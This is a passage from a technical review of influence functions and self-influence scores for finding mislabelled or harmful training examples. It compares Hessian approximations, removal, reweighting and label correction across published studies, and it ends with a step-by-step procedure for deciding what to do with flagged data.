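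Li and colleagues offer three explanations for their results. The first is error in estimating the inverse Hessian. With damping λ, the formula uses (H + λI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. They argue that if H has low rank, meaning the loss is flat in almost all directions, this inverse is close to I/λ. The influence function would then rank examples just as plain inner products do, which could explain why LiSSA and the Hessian-free scores did about equally well.

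Their proof expands the inverse into a series:

(H + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ)(I − H/λ + H²/λ² − …)

The series converges only if every curvature is smaller than λ, and low rank does not guarantee this. In a direction with curvature h, the exact inverse multiplies a gradient by 1/(h + λ), while the approximation multiplies it by 1/λ. For λ = 0.1, this gives:

| Curvature h | Exact multiplier | Approximation |
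|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 9.1 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 10 |

The approximation is exact in flat directions but wrong by a factor of 101 where the curvature is 100 times the damping. Low rank means there are few curved directions, but the approximation still fails if the gradients lie in them.

With the Gauss-Newton matrix, the training gradients lie entirely in the curved directions. If this matrix is flat in some direction, a small step that way leaves the predicted probabilities for every training example unchanged, to first order. Their losses then don't change either, so no training gradient has any component in that direction. The directions in which the approximation is exact are therefore irrelevant to self-influence. (The full Hessian also includes the network's own curvature, so for that matrix the argument is only approximate.)

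Li and colleagues state that they used the same damping as Grosse and colleagues, who set it to a tenth of each layer's average curvature. If only 1% of a layer's directions are curved, their average curvature is 100 times the layer's average and 1,000 times the damping. With damping set this way, a lower rank, meaning fewer curved directions, makes the approximation worse.

A simpler explanation may be that LiSSA matched the Hessian-free scores because it ran for only 10 iterations. If the curvature in one direction is 100 times that in another, the exact inverse Hessian gives the flatter direction 100 times the weight. But if LiSSA's step size times the curvature is 0.1 and 0.001 in the two directions, ten iterations give the flatter one only 1.6 times the weight, so the result stays close to the plain gradient.

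DataInf distorts the inverse differently, by averaging the inverses of the individual Hessians instead of inverting the average Hessian. Suppose one example out of 250 has a curvature of 250 in some direction, and the others have none. The average curvature is 1, so with λ = 0.1 the inverse should multiply the gradient in that direction by 0.91. DataInf multiplies it by 9.96, close to the 10 it would use if the direction had no curvature. It would therefore exaggerate the self-influence of outliers, whose gradients lie partly in directions that few other examples' gradients share.

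### Convergence and distance

The second explanation is that influence functions assume a converged model, and it is hard to tell when a fine-tuned language model has converged. As training continued, the gradient-based methods had low and unstable accuracy, while representation similarity kept working well. This problem does carry over to self-influence. Training on the mixed datasets lasted up to 50 epochs, which may have made the gradients of many examples tiny.

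Li and colleagues' third explanation, which they consider the most fundamental, is that influence functions measure changes in a model's parameters, which may not reflect changes in its behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on harmless examples moved its parameters as far as fine-tuning it on harmful ones (a distance of 0.13 in both cases), but only the harmful examples broke its safety training.

Cross-influence depends on the direction of the parameter change as well as this distance, because it multiplies the change by the gradient of the answer's loss. If that gradient is (1, 0), moving the parameters by (−0.13, 0) lowers the loss by 0.13, while moving them by (0, 0.13) has no effect.

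The objection applies better to self-influence. Without the Hessian, an example's score at a given checkpoint depends only on the length of its gradient, which determines how far a plain gradient step on that example moves the parameters. Two examples can therefore have the same score even if one makes the model dangerous and the other does not.

### The right category and the right cause

Li and colleagues count a training example as influential if it belongs to the same category as the answer. This may favour representation similarity, which would probably identify harmful examples even in a model that had never trained on them. Leave-one-out influence, by contrast, could be close to zero for each of 20 similar harmful examples, because the other 19 would remain in the training data.

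They also fine-tuned new models on the examples each method had ranked highest. On two of three tasks, the examples chosen by representation similarity produced better models. This shows that those examples were good training data, but not that they had caused the first model's answers.

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, and phrased the test questions differently from their source and every other training document. Representation similarity did poorly in every setting. BM25, a search formula based on shared words, did well because the function names were distinctive.

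The gradient-based methods did worse when more documents stated the same fact. EK-FAC found the right document in 70% of cases when there was one per fact, but found 45% of the documents when there were 50. The rate for TRAK, which uses compressed gradients and a different approximation of the curvature, fell from about 90% to below 10%. Self-influence has a similar weakness, since documents that support one another can all get low scores.

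Retraining gives a better standard for judging influence scores than categories do. Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences containing a particular grammatical construction or fact. They kept only test items that the model trained with those sentences got right and the model trained without them got wrong, then looked for the ten most influential of about 5 million sentences.

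For sentences like "There are few cars", 86% of the ten top-ranked training examples contained the relevant construction when ranked by the best influence estimate. This fell to 30% for reflexives such as "himself", where BM25, a keyword-based ranking method, reached 100%. For facts, the best figure was 35%. Facts were also hard to isolate, because removing the sentences that supported them lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points.

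Many of the apparent misses were still relevant. A sentence about a boy who hurt his knee may help a model learn that "the boy hurt himself" is correct. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether such sentences matter. They trained five models with about 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and used EK-FAC to rank the sentences by influence on 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that contained it, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, and retrained.

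Accuracy on new test items fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than when random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency were removed. The drop was larger than with random removal for every phenomenon in all five models. A test that counted only sentences containing the phenomenon would have classed all 60,000 as mistakes.

This is strong evidence that influence estimates can find groups of examples that matter. But Dai and colleagues divided each sentence's influence by the square root of its self-influence, so their result mainly supports using a gradient's direction rather than its size. The result also concerns large groups of examples. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting examples.

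Some methods also measure influence on something other than the loss. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, argue that measuring influence on the loss for one answer favours training texts with similar wording. They instead measure influence on a direction in the model's activations that represents a trait, such as "evil". They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets in which half the examples were bad, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice. Removing the examples with the most influence on the trait and retraining reduced the trait more than removing those picked by standard influence functions. Self-influence can't benefit from this change because it always measures an example's effect on its own loss.

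### Taking the model's confidence out of the score

Yu and colleagues attribute part of the failure in their tests to the loss function. If the model gives a token probability p, the gradient of the usual loss is 1 − p times the gradient of the negative log-odds, −ln(p/(1 − p)). A model that has learned a fact gives the fact's key words high probability, so 1 − p is small and those words contribute little to the influence score.

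Using the log-odds gradient removes this factor. In one setting with plain inner products, this raised the share of correct documents found from 1% to 35%. Combining it with counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised the share to 100%.

Yu and colleagues also found this improvement when they removed the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model. Accuracy on an existing benchmark of facts fell by 8% when they used the usual scores to choose the documents, and by 40% when they used the log-odds version.

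For self-influence, the same change would remove most of the signal that identifies wrong labels. Dividing a token's gradient by 1 − p divides its squared length by (1 − p)². In the last layer, the error factor lies between about (1 − p)² and 2(1 − p)², as shown earlier, so after the division it lies between about 1 and 2, however well the model predicts the token.

With two labels, it is exactly 2 both for a wrong label that the model gives probability 0.02 and for a right one that the model gives 0.98, so at a single checkpoint the last-layer score would rank examples only by the size of their features. The change may help find the source of a well-learned fact, but it is unsuitable for finding label errors.

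### Does a better Hessian help?

In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits and compared influence scores from increasingly accurate approximations of the Hessian. More accurate approximations consistently gave better scores. Most of the error came from K-FAC's curvature values, which the last step of EK-FAC corrects.

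K-FAC gets these values wrong when large activations and large errors tend to occur together. Suppose an activation is 1 for 1% of tokens and 0 for the rest, and the squared error is 100 for those 1% and 1 otherwise. The average squared activation is 0.01 and the average squared error is 1.99, so K-FAC estimates the curvature as their product, 0.0199. The true average of the squared gradient is 0.01 × 100 = 1. Without damping, K-FAC would make the self-influence of these rare tokens about 50 times too high, and EK-FAC's last step would correct this.

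Sindlinger and colleagues found that K-FAC worked better than Hessian-free gradients on all four grammatical constructions, but that adding the EK-FAC correction did not clearly help. This need not contradict the result on digits. They measured whether the top sentences had a chosen property, a measure that can stay the same even when the influence estimates become more accurate. They also used compressed gradients and much larger models.

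Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 attribution methods with one another rather than with a known right answer. They fine-tuned seven language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on five datasets and used each method to score 1,000 documents for each combination of model and dataset. Gradient-based rankings had little in common with rankings based on activations or shared words, so representation similarity is a poor substitute for a gradient-based score, even if it is better at some tasks.

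The rankings with and without the Hessian were also almost uncorrelated on average. This is further evidence against treating the inverse Hessian as a multiple of the identity, which would leave the order unchanged. Yet the scores from one method could often predict which of two documents the other would rank higher. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods can agree on pairs of documents without agreeing on the full ranking.

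For a single query, however, the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way determines Kendall's tau, a standard measure of rank correlation. If they agree on 75% of pairs, tau is 0.5. More likely, the two rankings agreed for some queries and were roughly reversed for others, so the correlations averaged nearly zero. Schoenegger and Roth fitted a separate weight for each query, and a negative weight can turn a reversed ranking into a good predictor.

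A change of sign could cause such a reversal in cross-influence but not in self-influence, as long as the curvature is positive. The Hessian can still change a self-influence ranking, but none of these studies measured by how much on a large language model.

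## Deciding whether to remove, correct or down-weight flagged examples

A high self-influence score means that the model predicted an example badly at the saved checkpoints, but it doesn't identify the cause. For example, a dataset might contain four photographs: a cat labelled "chair", a hairless cat labelled "cat", a blurred animal that could be a cat or a small dog, and a cat almost hidden behind a sofa. If the model gives each recorded label a probability of 0.1 and puts the rest on one other label, the error factor is 2 × 0.9² = 1.62 for all four. If their features are also equally large, their scores are equal. Only the first photograph has a wrong label, and deleting all four may remove the only hairless cat in the dataset.

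Flagged examples in real datasets also include both labelling errors and ambiguous cases. *Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) studies a training method that estimates gradients without a backward pass and caps any estimate that is too large. Among the SNLI sentence pairs that most often hit the cap, some had wrong labels and others were ambiguous. Detectors can also mistake examples from rare classes for labelling errors. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) reports that calibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities to match how often it is right, helped detectors based on losses and margins separate minority-class examples from mislabelled ones.

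### Why rare examples can be worth memorizing

Feldman and Zhang tested a theory of why memorizing such examples can improve accuracy. The theory treats a dataset as a mixture of many groups, such as breeds or camera angles, most of them rare. If a group makes up one in 50,000 of all photographs, a training set of 50,000 will contain about one member, and so will a test set of the same size. The model has no other examples of that group to learn from, so it has to memorize that one.

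A training algorithm cannot distinguish the only example of a rare group from a lone mislabelled example. If most labels are right, a model that memorizes both is more accurate than one that memorizes neither. Memorizing the rare example improves accuracy on its group, while memorizing the mislabelled one does little harm because few test items resemble it.

On ImageNet, about 32% of the training photographs had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. The memorized photographs therefore contributed more to accuracy than average, even though they included the mislabeled ones.

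The effect on CIFAR-100 was more concentrated. Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorized training image clearly raised accuracy on a test image. These training images made up at most 2% of the training set, and removing them lowered overall accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss.

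Some of this benefit comes from how the photographs were collected. The pairs with the strongest influence made up less than a fifth of the total, and almost all of them were near-duplicates or came from the same set of photos. A deployed model would rarely receive a near-copy of a training image. But in most of the other pairs, the images merely looked alike, as the theory predicts.

Suppose each mislabeled example causes an average of 0.2 errors on a test set, and each rare but correct example prevents 0.5. If 300 of 1,000 flagged examples are mislabeled and 700 are rare but correct, deleting them all gains 60 correct predictions and loses 350. Deleting the whole list helps only if more than about 71% of it is mislabeled. Deleting or correcting just the 300 mislabeled examples avoids the loss, but someone has to find them first.

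### When removal pays

Bejan and colleagues removed the examples with the highest ABIF scores from four datasets and retrained. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, and F1 here measures how many words an answer shares with the recorded answer.

| Training data | Test data | Removed | All data | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paracrawl | News translation | 90% | 21.36 BLEU | 30.45 BLEU |
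| Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 5% | 20.55 F1 | 23.52 F1 |
| Natural Questions | Natural Questions | 10% | 63.97 F1 | 63.06 F1 |
| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 2% | 80.17 F1 | 79.72 F1 |
| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 10% | 80.17 F1 | 76.96 F1 |
| Wikipedia comments | Wikipedia comments | 5% | 92.61% accuracy | 93.15% accuracy |
| Wikipedia comments | News-site comments | 10% | 95.28% accuracy | 95.42% accuracy |

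TriviaQA is a carefully made set of quiz questions. Removing examples from its own training data made results worse, and the harm grew as more were removed. The gain on TriviaQA in the second row is for a model trained on Natural Questions. Bejan and colleagues report the best of three choices of layers for each dataset, so the gains are probably a little too high, while the losses occurred even with the best choice.

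The large gain on Paracrawl depended on having plenty of data. Training used 25.6 million sentence pairs (200,000 steps of 128), about a quarter of the corpus. Removing 90% of the corpus left 10 million pairs, which the model saw two or three times each, so it trained for just as long on better text. Part of the gain may also come from matching the test set, because the scoring model's training data and the test sentences both came from the WMT17 translation collection. Sentences that resembled this collection would tend to get low scores and stay in the training set.

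Removing examples leaves less data, so a long enough training run has to repeat what remains. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments on models with up to 9 billion parameters in which unfiltered web text became better to train on than filtered text once the filtered text had to be repeated.

Removing flagged examples helps when most of them are wrong and enough good examples remain. The benefit also looks larger when the test data do not share the training data's labelling errors.

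Image datasets with many wrong labels meet the first condition. Li and colleagues, who compared self-influence with plain loss, also retrained their image models without the examples flagged by their own gradient-pattern method. Test accuracy rose in all 22 settings, by 11.6 points on average and by up to 47. Removing the same number of random examples changed accuracy by at most two points, so the gain came from the choice of examples. But between 5% and 60% of the labels in these datasets were wrong, and the method ignores the length of the gradient, so the result does not carry over to removing examples by self-influence from a clean dataset.

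### Outlier gradient analysis

In *Outlier Gradient Analysis*, Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2025) search for harmful examples by looking for unusual gradients. They compute each example's gradient on the trained model, usually for the last layer only, and pass the gradients to an outlier detector. One detector flags the longest gradients, which gives the same ranking as gradient-only self-influence at one checkpoint. Another, isolation forest, repeatedly splits the gradients at random and flags those that end up alone after few splits, so it can use direction as well as length.

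They tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with labels from human annotators, removing 5% of the training data and retraining. The table's last column shows a rival method that ranks examples by the probability of the recorded label, which gives the same order as ranking by loss. All results are percentages, and the accuracies are averages over five runs.

| Labels | Wrong labels | All data | Longest gradients removed | Lowest probabilities removed |
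|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, majority vote | 9 | 90.87 | 92.21 | 91.38 |
| CIFAR-10, one annotator | 17 | 89.17 | 90.25 | 90.09 |
| CIFAR-10, worst annotator | 40 | 82.27 | 82.99 | 83.65 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40 | 57.36 | 61.40 | 60.51 |

Removal helped in every row, but choosing examples by gradient length was better than choosing them by probability by less than a point in three rows, and worse in the other. In the two datasets with 40% wrong labels, a 5% cut can remove at most an eighth of the errors. But the error rate alone does not determine how much to remove. When Chhabra and colleagues varied the share removed from 2.5% to 12.5%, removing the examples with the longest gradients worked best at 12.5% for the two cleaner versions of CIFAR-10 and at 2.5% for the noisiest.

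Finding more errors did not always produce a better model either. On an artificial set of 250 points with 20 flipped labels, the gradient-length rule correctly classified 98% of the points as clean or mislabelled, but retraining without the flagged points lowered test accuracy from 90% to 87%. Isolation forest classified only 96% of the points correctly, yet retraining without the points it flagged raised test accuracy to 96%. The test set had only 100 points, so the drop from 90% to 87% could be chance. Still, a team that measures only how many errors it found could miss such a drop.

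Chhabra and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in four text classification tasks, kept the best-ranked 70% of the examples, and fine-tuned RoBERTa on them. Isolation forest did best on three tasks and tied with Hessian-based self-influence on the fourth. Removing 30% of the examples suits data in which 20% of the labels are wrong, but would be far too much for most real datasets.

### Letting training choose among score bands

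With a fixed cut, someone must choose in advance what share of examples to remove, and the model never sees those examples again. For more flexibility, Bejan and colleagues divided the ranking into equal bands and picked the training data with a bandit algorithm, a method for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs.

At each step, the algorithm draws a band at random according to its current probabilities and trains on a batch from it. It then computes a reward and raises the probability of drawing bands with high rewards. One version of the reward is the fractional drop in loss from that step, so a fall from 2.0 to 1.9 gives a reward of 0.05. Another is how closely the batch's gradient aligns with the gradient on a batch of development data. A small amount of random exploration keeps every band's probability above zero.

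| Dataset and measure | All data | Fixed cut | Bandit, 10 bands | Bandit, 25 bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paracrawl, BLEU | 21.36 | 30.45 | 30.45 | 31.38 |
| Natural Questions, F1 | 63.97 | 63.06 | 64.33 | 64.01 |
| Wikipedia comments, F1 | 67.37 | 67.22 | 70.56 | 67.58 |

Bejan and colleagues emphasise the bandit's gains over the fixed cut, which exceed 1.2 points on Natural Questions. The gain over ordinary training is smaller, at 0.36 points, because the cut itself lowered the score. On the comments, a gain of 3.2 points with 10 bands shrank to 0.2 with 25, so the number of bands needs tuning. On TriviaQA, the bandit matched ordinary training.

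The algorithm's choices fit the idea that the value of high-scoring examples depends on the dataset. On Paracrawl, it soon stopped using the top 92% of the ranking, which is close to the best fixed cut. On the Wikipedia comments, it used the highest band heavily throughout training, even though many of the labels in that band are probably wrong. When Bejan and colleagues trained models on single bands of Natural Questions, the model trained on the top band was by far the worst, but it still answered some questions correctly.

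To check whether self-influence mattered, they also formed bands by text length, word rarity, word overlap between question and passage, and question type. On Natural Questions, none of these raised the share of exactly correct answers, whereas self-influence bands raised it by 0.67 points. The best of the alternative bands raised F1 by 0.23 points, not far below the 0.36 for self-influence. A control with random bands would show how much of the gain comes from the bandit algorithm.

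### Filtering and reweighting pretraining data

Thakkar and colleagues apply self-influence to pretraining in a method called PRESENCE. Its simpler version discards the highest-scoring web texts before training a second model. As a control, they trained another model after discarding the lowest-scoring texts instead. They fine-tuned each model on English data and tested it in other languages. In the first three tests the models answer questions, in XNLI they identify how two sentences are related, and in WikiAnn they find names in a text.

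| Test | Random texts | Highest scores discarded | Lowest scores discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| XQuAD | 72.33 | 73.40 | 70.17 |
| MLQA | 61.60 | 61.95 | 59.72 |
| TyDi QA | 49.09 | 51.64 | 47.92 |
| XNLI | 69.98 | 71.22 | 68.64 |
| WikiAnn | 41.42 | 44.63 | 37.39 |

The order is the same in every row. All three models trained for the same number of steps, so the first column already serves as a comparison with random removal. This is good evidence that the highest-scoring web texts were less useful than average for these tests.

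The full version of PRESENCE avoids training two models by changing the weights during a single run. For every batch, it computes a score for each micro-batch, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. If the result for micro-batch i is sᵢ, its gradient gets the weight

wᵢ = exp(τsᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(τsⱼ)

For the first 100,000 of a million training steps, τ is 1, so examples with high scores count more. After that it is −1, so they count less. The reasoning is that early in training, when the model knows little, high scores come mostly from new material, and later they come mostly from noise.

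Suppose one of four micro-batches scores higher than the other three, which are equal. Its standardised score is 1.73, and each of the others gets −0.58. The high-scoring micro-batch gets 77% of the total weight in the first stage and 3% in the second. Because of the standardisation, these weights are almost the same whether its score is 1% higher than the others or a hundred times higher. Each micro-batch holds 128 texts, so down-weighting one because of a few bad texts also down-weights many good ones.

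The largest reported gains are for mT5-large. On translated XQuAD questions, it scored 62.78 with ordinary training and 83.15 with PRESENCE. But the smaller mT5-base scored 78.76 on that test with ordinary training. With ordinary training, mT5-large scored below mT5-base in eight of ten comparisons, although a larger model would usually do better. It trained with half the batch size, and its ordinary training run may have gone badly. The gains for mT5-base, from 0.1 to 3.9 points, are probably a better estimate of how much PRESENCE helps.

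Even some of those are uncertain. Two ordinary mT5-base models appear in different tables, one trained for 200,000 steps and the other for a million. The model trained for longer did more than a point worse on two of the translated tests, so differences of about a point may be noise.

The evidence for the order of the two stages is also mixed. In shorter runs, Thakkar and colleagues tried favouring high scores throughout, favouring low scores throughout, and reversing the stages. On translated XNLI, all these variants beat ordinary training by 2.0 to 2.3 points, and the proposed order beat it by 2.7. On TyDi QA with English-only fine-tuning, all of them did worse than ordinary training.

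PRESENCE also took 30% more training time. Matlin and colleagues argue that a fair test gives every method the same total computing budget, including the computation used to find the rule. Here, that would mean training the ordinary model for 30% longer.

Down-weighting can harm a model in a less visible way. In the clipping experiments, capping the gradients of mislabelled examples improved accuracy, but capping those of ambiguous examples made the model overconfident. Ambiguous examples normally penalise a model for being too certain. Capping their gradients weakened that penalty, so the model assigned probabilities above 0.9 too often.

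### Correcting instead of deleting

Correcting a label removes the error and keeps the example, but a self-influence score does not show what the correct label is. The method of Li and colleagues proposes one. In the 19 settings with known true classes, the proposed label was correct for 39% to 93% of the mislabeled examples, with a median of 73%.

Proposed labels are useful to a reviewer, but accepting them without review is risky. Suppose 960 of 1,000 flagged labels are wrong and the proposals are right for 73% of those 960. Accepting every proposal would correct about 700 labels, leave about 260 wrong and replace 40 correct labels with wrong ones. The training set would then contain about 300 wrong labels that deleting the flagged examples would have removed.

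For language models, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* compared deletion, double weighting and rewriting on the same 2.5% of the fine-tuning data. It used cross-influence to choose examples related to a target behaviour, such as admitting that a question has no known answer. Deletion and double weighting had weak, inconsistent effects in all four models. Rewriting the answers to show the behaviour worked better, and it also worked better than rewriting the answers in randomly chosen examples.

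In a test on refusing harmful requests, rewriting raised the score on one benchmark from 0.792 to 0.880, compared with 0.795 for random rewriting and 0.784 for deletion. But the score on a benchmark of harmless requests fell from 0.516 to 0.252 because the model refused too many of them. The rewrites taught a new behaviour rather than repairing errors, so the result supports correction only indirectly. It does show that editing an example can help even when deleting it does not. Matlin and colleagues note more generally that removing, reweighting and replacing data are different experiments, and that evidence for one does not justify another.

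### A decision procedure

1. Correct the ranking for text length and remove duplicates, as described earlier. Set aside a development set for choosing among options and a test set for the final check, and have people verify the labels in both.
2. Inspect the ranking by band. Read about 50 examples from each of several score bands, including the lowest, and sort them into wrong labels, corrupted inputs, rare but correct cases, ambiguous cases and hard ones. If wrong or corrupted examples are a minority even in the top band, do not delete the band.
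3. Correct where possible. Fix wrong labels by hand, and delete examples that nobody can repair. Keep rare and hard ones. If several annotators labelled an ambiguous example, train on their split: three votes to two becomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.
4. If there are too many examples to read, prepare several training sets: all the data, the data without the flagged examples, and the data without an equal number of random examples from the same classes and lengths. Add one without the highest-loss examples.
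5. Retrain on each set with the same number of steps and several seeds. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), which filtered fine-tuning data by influence, used 12 runs per dataset, combining four initialisations with three data orders. If runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the 95% margin of error on a difference between two averages is about 0.7 points with three runs each and 0.25 with twelve.
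6. Compare the results with both controls. If removing flagged examples beats random removal but not the full data, those examples are worth less than average but still help, so keep them or try a lower weight. Remove them only if the model also beats the one trained on everything.
7. Check what else changed, including calibration and abilities unrelated to the target. Test safety as well, since harmless-looking outliers in fine-tuning data can weaken a model's safety training, as Wang and colleagues recount.
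8. Test rare groups separately, such as small classes, dialects and unusual topics. If accuracy on a group with 100 of 10,000 test items falls from 80% to 70%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.1 points. When a group loses accuracy, put its correctly labelled examples back and retrain.
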